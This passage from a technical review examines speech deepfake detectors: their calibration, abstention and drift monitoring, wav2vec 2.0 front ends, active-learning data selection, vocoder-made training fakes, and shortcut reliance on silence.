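Newer detectors' probabilities are still badly miscalibrated when the data change. *From Scores to Evidence* reports the expected calibration error, the average gap between a predicted probability and how often the prediction comes true. Across 60 runs of detectors with self-supervised front ends, the median was 0.26 on In-the-Wild, 0.60 on the 2021 deepfake set and 0.85 on WaveFake. The best detectors had errors of 0.03 to 0.05 on development data from the same benchmark as their training set.

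*Trusted Fake Audio Detection Based on Dirichlet Distribution* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2025) builds uncertainty into the training loss. The detector outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class, *e*₁ and *e*₂. The probability of the first class is (*e*₁ + 1)/(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + 2), and the uncertainty is 2/(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + 2). Evidence of 8 and 0 gives a probability of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Evidence of 89 and 9 gives the same probability but an uncertainty of 0.02. As with the energy score, the total matters as well as the balance, but here the loss depends on the total, so the detector can learn to use it.

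For the AASIST detector, the method reduced an adaptive version of the calibration error from 0.150 to 0.016, averaged over three test sets. The improvement may look larger than it is, because Ding and colleagues calculated the original detector's confidence by rescaling its raw scores to lie between 0 and 1. The method hardly improved detection on the hardest test, the 2021 deepfake set, where the EER fell from 20.28% to 19.91%. A calibrated detector can still be wrong often, but its confidence scores better indicate when it is likely to be wrong.

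Few warning signs find a detector's errors better than closeness to the decision threshold. *From Scores to Evidence* ranked 4,080 recordings by each of several warning signs and checked how many of a combined detector's errors appeared in the first 20%. When recordings were ranked by closeness to the threshold, 61.5% of the errors appeared there, compared with 24.3% when they were ranked by distance to the nearest reference recording. A random selection would be expected to contain 20%. With another version of the detector, declining to decide on the 10% of recordings closest to the threshold reduced the error rate on the rest to 4.87%, from about 8.4% on the full set. The test used labels from the same recordings to set the decision threshold, so a detector in use would probably gain less.

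Distance from familiar data is more useful for noticing that the attacks have changed. *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection* (Wang, Ge and Yamagishi, 2025) compares whole batches of synthetic speech with a reference set by measuring how far apart their feature distributions are. In a test on 12 text-to-speech systems, newer systems tended to be further from the reference, even for a large detector that had an EER of 0% on all of them. An operator could use this measure as a warning before errors rise, but not to decide whether to refer a particular call.

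Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, use the Mahalanobis distance to decide whether to accept a detector's output for each recording. Their monitor measures the distance from the recording's vector to the real training speech and to the spoofed training speech. It accepts the detector's output if the recording is close to exactly one of these classes and refers the recording for review if it is close to both or neither. "Close" means within the distance that covers 95% of that class's training recordings.

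The plain Mahalanobis distance can be unstable because detector vectors barely vary in some directions, where a tiny deviation produces a huge distance. Prokeš and colleagues therefore replace most of the covariance matrix with one that has equal spread in every direction. On In-the-Wild, one of their four detectors accepted 61.72% of the fakes without the monitor and 0.02% with it, but the monitor referred 79.5% of all recordings. Referring the same share at random would have left about 13% of the fakes accepted, so the monitor is better than chance at catching fakes the detector would accept. Still, few organisations could review four-fifths of their recordings. Across the four detectors, the monitor referred between 58% and 91% of In-the-Wild.

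Abstention also does not solve the problem of setting thresholds without labels. The 2022 study chose its abstention threshold using the test set's division into known and unknown trials. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) took a decision threshold from the 2019 data and applied it to In-the-Wild. The detector's EER there was 11.2%, but it rejected 78.7% of the real speech at the transferred threshold.

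Zhou and Wang also prove that a strictly increasing transformation of the scores cannot change the EER, because it keeps the recordings in the same order. It can only move the effective threshold. A correction they fitted without labels reduced false rejections on In-the-Wild to 47.3%, but on a sample of the 2021 deepfake set, where 96% of the recordings were fake, it made the detector accept every one of them.

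The 2022 study proposed calibrated detection scores as future work, and *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea. It converts scores into log-likelihood ratios, where a value of log 3 means the evidence is three times as likely under one explanation as under the other. A bank or court can then set its threshold from how serious each kind of error would be and how common it expects fakes to be. But the conversion needs calibration recordings that represent the speech the detector will be used on, and these are hard to obtain for an attack nobody has seen yet.

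Even a well-chosen referral helps only if the reviewer can judge the recording better than the detector. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) recommends considering human review when a detector is uncertain, because people and detectors make different mistakes. But the listeners in its study identified only 71.2% of fakes overall, and 65.4% of those from commercial systems and generators based on language models.

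## Using pre-trained features and selected training data against unseen attacks

A detector that abstains passes difficult recordings to someone else. Wang and Yamagishi also tried to build detectors that make fewer mistakes on new attacks, first by using features from large pre-trained networks and then by adding training data.

### Pre-trained front ends

The LFCC detector had an EER of about 3% on the 2019 evaluation set but 23% to 27% on the 2021 deepfake set. In the front-end study, Wang and Yamagishi replaced LFCC with wav2vec 2.0, a self-supervised network pre-trained to identify the content of hidden parts of a recording from several candidates. They then fine-tuned the network, training it further together with the back end on the 2019 training set. The EER on the 2021 deepfake set fell to between 4.75% and 6.68%, depending on the back end and the seed.

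Fine-tuning also made an elaborate back end unnecessary. A back end that only averages the features and applies a linear layer had an EER of 16% to 17% on the 2019 set with a fixed front end, but about 2% with fine-tuning. With the LSTM back end, the EER fell from 14.49% to 0.12% on attack A17 but rose from 0.17% to 12.86% on attack A11.

To find out which frequencies the detectors use, Wang and Yamagishi removed one band at a time from the test recordings. On 1,400 recordings from the 2019 set, removing 5.6 to 7.2 kHz raised the LFCC detector's EER from 4% to 46%, close to guessing. The same filter raised the EER of the fine-tuned detector with the same back end only from 2.1% to 3.1%, but removing the frequencies below 0.8 kHz raised it to 29.9%. Wang and Yamagishi conclude that the self-supervised detectors rely mostly on 0.1 to 2.4 kHz, where the cues seem to carry over better to other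 test sets. Removing low frequencies also removes much of the speech itself, so the small effect at high frequencies is more informative.

Some of the accuracy still comes from silence in the recordings. In *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created using neural vocoders*, Wang and Yamagishi trained a similar detector and tested it on the 2019 test recordings. When they trimmed the silence from those recordings, the detector's EER rose from 2.98% to 15.56%.

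### How the active-learning loop works

Even a fine-tuned detector has learned from only six attacks and 20 speakers. More data are easy to collect, but they take time to train on and some may do harm. Active learning lets the detector's own scores determine which data to add. In the active-learning study, Wang and Yamagishi began with a wav2vec 2.0 detector already trained on the 2019 training set, which serves as the starting set. They cut the recordings in a larger pool into segments of at most four seconds and ran this loop:

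1. Give every segment in the pool a certainty score based on the detector's energy score.
2. Move the 2,560 segments with the lowest certainty into the training set.
3. Fine-tune the detector on the enlarged training set for five epochs, or passes through the data.
4. Repeat with the updated detector, for eight rounds and 20,480 segments in total.

A detector should learn most from segments that are hard for it to classify, but always choosing those with the lowest certainty scores can fill the training set with similar material. Wang and Yamagishi therefore proposed a variant that discards the 2,560 segments with the highest certainty in each round, then adds 2,560 chosen at random from the rest.

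They compared both methods with purely random selection, with energy selection in reverse, and with a method that scores segments by their distance from adversarial samples, which are inputs altered to mislead the detector. They also trained a detector on the starting set and the whole pool at once.

Pool A has 4,736 real and 10,275 spoofed recordings from 11 attacks. They come from FMFCC-A, a Mandarin dataset, and from ESPnet text-to-speech systems trained on LibriTTS, a collection of English audiobook speech. Pool B contains all of pool A, plus ESPnet speech in the LJSpeech voice, entries to the Blizzard Challenge 2019, and 6,000 real recordings from VoxCeleb, a varied collection with more than a thousand speakers. In total, it has 11,011 real and 18,000 spoofed recordings from 45 attacks. Eight rounds use up pool A but only 37% of pool B.

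### Results with the two pools

The table gives EERs after the last round, averaged over three runs.

| Training data added | 2021 deepfake, pool B | WaveFake, pool B | 2021 deepfake, pool A | WaveFake, pool A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting detector) | 5.68% | 15.20% | 5.68% | 15.20% |
| Energy selection | 3.08% | 8.29% | 3.49% | 17.94% |
| Removal, then random choice | 3.14% | 8.66% | 3.28% | 16.21% |
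| Random choice | 3.37% | 9.36% | 3.78% | 16.63% |
| Adversarial-sample distance | 5.06% | 11.65% | 3.71% | 16.31% |
| Energy selection in reverse | 4.08% | 12.84% | 3.30% | 14.76% |
| Whole pool at once | 3.22% | 9.69% | 3.91% | 16.39% |

With pool B, energy selection nearly halved both error rates and did at least as well as training on the whole pool. It reduced the EER on the 2021 telephone test from 7.67% to 4.19%. The removal variant eventually did about as well, but its error rates fell more slowly from round to round, so Wang and Yamagishi prefer energy selection if only one method can be used. They advise against the adversarial-sample method, which was more complicated than random choice and worse on both test sets in the table.

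Pool A lowered the error on the 2021 deepfake set almost as much as pool B did, but with pool A nearly every method raised the error on WaveFake. Energy selection had the highest WaveFake error of all, at 17.94%. Extra data can therefore improve detection of one set of new attacks and worsen it for another, and the designer may not find this out without testing on both.

### What the loop selected

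Energy selection mostly added real speech. Roughly four-fifths of the segments selected from pool B over all eight rounds were real, although real speech makes up only 38% of the pool's recordings. The share rose from about half in the first round to 96% in the last. VoxCeleb alone supplied 77% of the segments selected in each of the last two rounds.

The results of the removal variant support the same conclusion. After the first round it discarded almost no real speech, and much of what it discarded was synthetic speech from the Blizzard Challenge. Wang and Yamagishi suggest that the loop was correcting an imbalance in the starting set, which has about nine spoofed recordings for every real one.

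If they are right, adding varied real speech until the classes are balanced might work nearly as well and would be much simpler. The study does not include that comparison. Training on a random sample of VoxCeleb alone would show whether the energy score selects especially useful recordings or mainly selects real ones.

### How much the selection itself contributes

Random choice from pool B achieved about 89% of the improvement on the 2021 deepfake set and 85% on WaveFake. Energy selection was better than random choice on all four test sets, so it may have a real advantage, but that advantage is small compared with the benefit of having pool B.

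With pool A, energy selection, reverse selection, random choice and the adversarial-sample method had all used the whole pool by the eighth round, so their final training data differed only in the order in which it was added. Their EERs still ranged from 3.30% to 3.78% on the 2021 deepfake set and from 14.76% to 17.94% on WaveFake. With pool B, energy selection beat random choice by 0.29 and 1.07 percentage points, which is less than the spread with pool A. Order can matter because early additions get more training, but three runs per method are too few to attribute gaps this small to better selection.

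The loop does not reduce labelling work either, because every recording in the pool already has a label. Active learning usually reduces this work by having human annotators label only the examples that the model selects. Here it could reduce only the size of the training set and the training time. The reduction in time is uncertain, since the loop scores the remaining pool in every round and trains for 40 epochs in all, and Wang and Yamagishi do not report training times.

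If labels are available, a designer could also select the segments that the detector gets wrong, which the energy score does not take into account. *Dataset Pruning for Resource constrained Spoofed Audio Detection* (2022) uses this kind of approach to shrink an existing training set, ranking examples by measures such as the size of the model's error and whether the model forgets them during training.

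Pool B also overlaps with the WaveFake test. Frank and Schönherr built most of WaveFake from LJSpeech, which has a single female speaker, and used ESPnet for its complete text-to-speech samples. Pool B includes 200 real and 1,800 spoofed recordings associated with ESPnet and the same voice. In the first round, nearly a fifth of the segments chosen by energy selection came from these recordings. The detector could therefore have learned the voice, and perhaps the traces of some of the same software, before the test.

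Pool A contains no LJSpeech, and it brought little or no improvement on WaveFake. This suggests that the shared voice may have helped, but pool B also adds VoxCeleb and the Blizzard data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Running the loop on pool B without LJSpeech would test the effect of the shared voice. Until someone does that, the 2021 deepfake result is better evidence about unseen attacks than the larger drop on WaveFake.

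### The sign of the energy score

In *Estimating the confidence of speech spoofing countermeasure*, a low energy score means that the recording is probably unfamiliar. The certainty score in the active-learning study is the same formula with a minus sign in front, but the study still selects the recordings with the lowest values. Taken literally, that selects the recordings with the highest energy scores, which would be the most familiar ones by the earlier study's measure.

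The minus sign could be a naming mistake. Energy, as usually defined, already includes a minus sign, so "negative energy" should have none. But a sample output line in the instructions for Wang and Yamagishi's released software suggests that the code has the minus sign too. The line lists a detection score of −9.50 and a confidence score of −4.50. If the detection score is the difference between the logits, a minus sign in the confidence score implies logits of about −5.0 and 4.5. Without it, they would be about −14.0 and −4.5, which is less plausible for a network trained in the ordinary way. The line does not show whether the selection step takes the high or the low end of the ranking.

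The method selected a lot of VoxCeleb speech, which fits the intended direction better because these recordings are very different from the studio speech in the starting set. Whichever direction the code uses, it worked better with pool B than the reverse did, so the measured error rates are still valid. The explanation that uncertain recordings are the most useful remains unsettled. Anyone who implements the method from the printed formula should test both directions.

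In a later NII study, *Exploring Active Data Selection Strategies for Continuous Training in Deepfake Detection*, Furuhashi, Yamagishi and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to face images. They reduced a detector's EER from 22.5% to about 2.5% using 15% of the pool. Random selection worked better for the first two rounds, and energy selection worked better after that. They state that the labels are known in advance, and they report a time saving, with each epoch taking 1,303 seconds compared with 2,798 for the whole pool. Their test images come from the same datasets as the pool, so the low EER does not show how the detector would handle a new kind of fake.

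### Making fakes from real recordings

In the active-learning study, Wang and Yamagishi selected from existing synthetic speech. They next looked for a way to make it that takes less work. Most speech generators end with a vocoder, which turns a compact description of the sound into a waveform. In the vocoder study, they extracted that description from a real recording and had a vocoder rebuild the sound. The rebuilt speech has the same words and almost exactly the same timing as the original, but it contains the vocoder's artifacts. This method doesn't require building a full text-to-speech system, and a detector can't use the length of the silences to identify the fake.

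Wang and Yamagishi used four vocoders to turn the 2,580 real recordings in the 2019 training set into 10,320 fakes. The best version used vocoders they had fine-tuned on the same real recordings. Vocoders that worked at a different sampling rate gave worse results, perhaps because converting the sampling rate left its own artifacts.

Wang and Yamagishi added a contrastive loss to make use of the matching pairs. It moves the features of a real recording towards those of an altered copy and away from those of its rebuilt versions. The altered copies come from RawBoost, which adds noise and distortion to waveforms.

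| Training | 2021 telephone | 2021 deepfake | 2021 deepfake, silence trimmed | WaveFake | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 data | 7.53% | 6.67% | 23.62% | 15.76% | 26.65% |
| 2019 data with RawBoost | 3.63% | 3.65% | 13.64% | 26.37% | 16.17% |
| Vocoder-made fakes | 24.39% | 13.31% | 16.99% | 10.89% | 19.45% |
| Vocoder-made fakes with RawBoost, pairs and contrastive loss | 17.90% | 5.04% | 7.78% | 2.50% | 7.55% |

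The full method has by far the lowest error on the trimmed recordings and on In-the-Wild, so it seems to have learned more about synthesis and less about silence. It is much worse on the telephone test, but Wang and Yamagishi think training with telephone codecs might fix this. Its error on WaveFake is 2.50%, compared with 8.29% for active learning, but WaveFake includes HiFi-GAN and WaveGlow, two of the vocoder types used to make the training fakes. On the trimmed deepfake recordings, the detector does worse with vocoders that generate sound one sample at a time, a type missing from its training data.

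The method also depends on the front end. When Wang and Yamagishi trained the LFCC detector and AASIST on fake speech made with vocoders, error rates on several test sets were close to 50%.

Later projects scaled up this idea. In *Can Large-scale vocoded spoofed data improve speech spoofing countermeasure*, Wang and Yamagishi applied vocoders to VoxCeleb2, a much larger collection of real speech. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) uses 28 public vocoders and a training set of 100,000 files, about 90% of them fake. It assumes a vocoder is equivalent to an ideal text-to-speech or voice conversion system. That is a reasonable starting point, but a complete system can also make rhythm or pronunciation mistakes that a vocoded recording doesn't contain.

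### Larger datasets and the remaining shortcuts

NII's more recent detectors add a training stage between general pre-training and fine-tuning. In *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) used more than 56,000 hours of real speech and another 18,000 hours with various artifacts, covering over 100 languages. This is about 3,000 times as much data as the 2019 training set, which lasts 24 hours. Their AntiDeepfake models were robust to unseen deepfakes even before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Deepfake-Eval-2024, they consistently beat the best existing detectors that lacked this stage.

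The tests have also become harder. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a challenge in which attackers tuned their synthetic speech against stand-in detectors. The challenge also includes adversarial attacks for the first time. The attacks badly weakened the baseline detectors, but the competing teams did substantially better. Wang and colleagues (2026) note that the real speech comes from about 2,000 people in varied surroundings, compared with about 100 in earlier editions.

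Error rates on unfamiliar recordings are still well above those on the 2019 test. Zhou and Wang's detector had an EER of 11.2% on In-the-Wild in 2026, higher than the 7.55% in the vocoder study, but the two systems differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

More training data also does not automatically remove shortcuts. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* tests this by adding four seconds of silence to spoofed recordings from the 2019 evaluation set. Its detectors process only about four seconds of sound, so silence at the start may push most of the speech out of range, and silence at the end is a cleaner test. For a fine-tuned detector trained on the 2019 data, silence at the end raised the detection cost, a weighted sum of the two error rates, from 0.004 to about 0.18. With ASVspoof 5 training data added, the cost rose from 0.006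 to about 0.03. The larger training set greatly reduced the dependence on silence but did not eliminate it, probably because real and spoofed recordings in the ASVspoof 5 training data also differ in their silences.

Trimming silence and adding noise, echoes and codec effects during training made detectors much less sensitive, in relative terms, to added silence. But these detectors had a detection cost of at least 0.20 on the unaltered 2019 recordings, higher than the other detectors' cost even after silence was added. Their performance fell less on ASVspoof 5, however, so a developer who chose by the 2019 test results would pick a detector whose performance drops more on new data.
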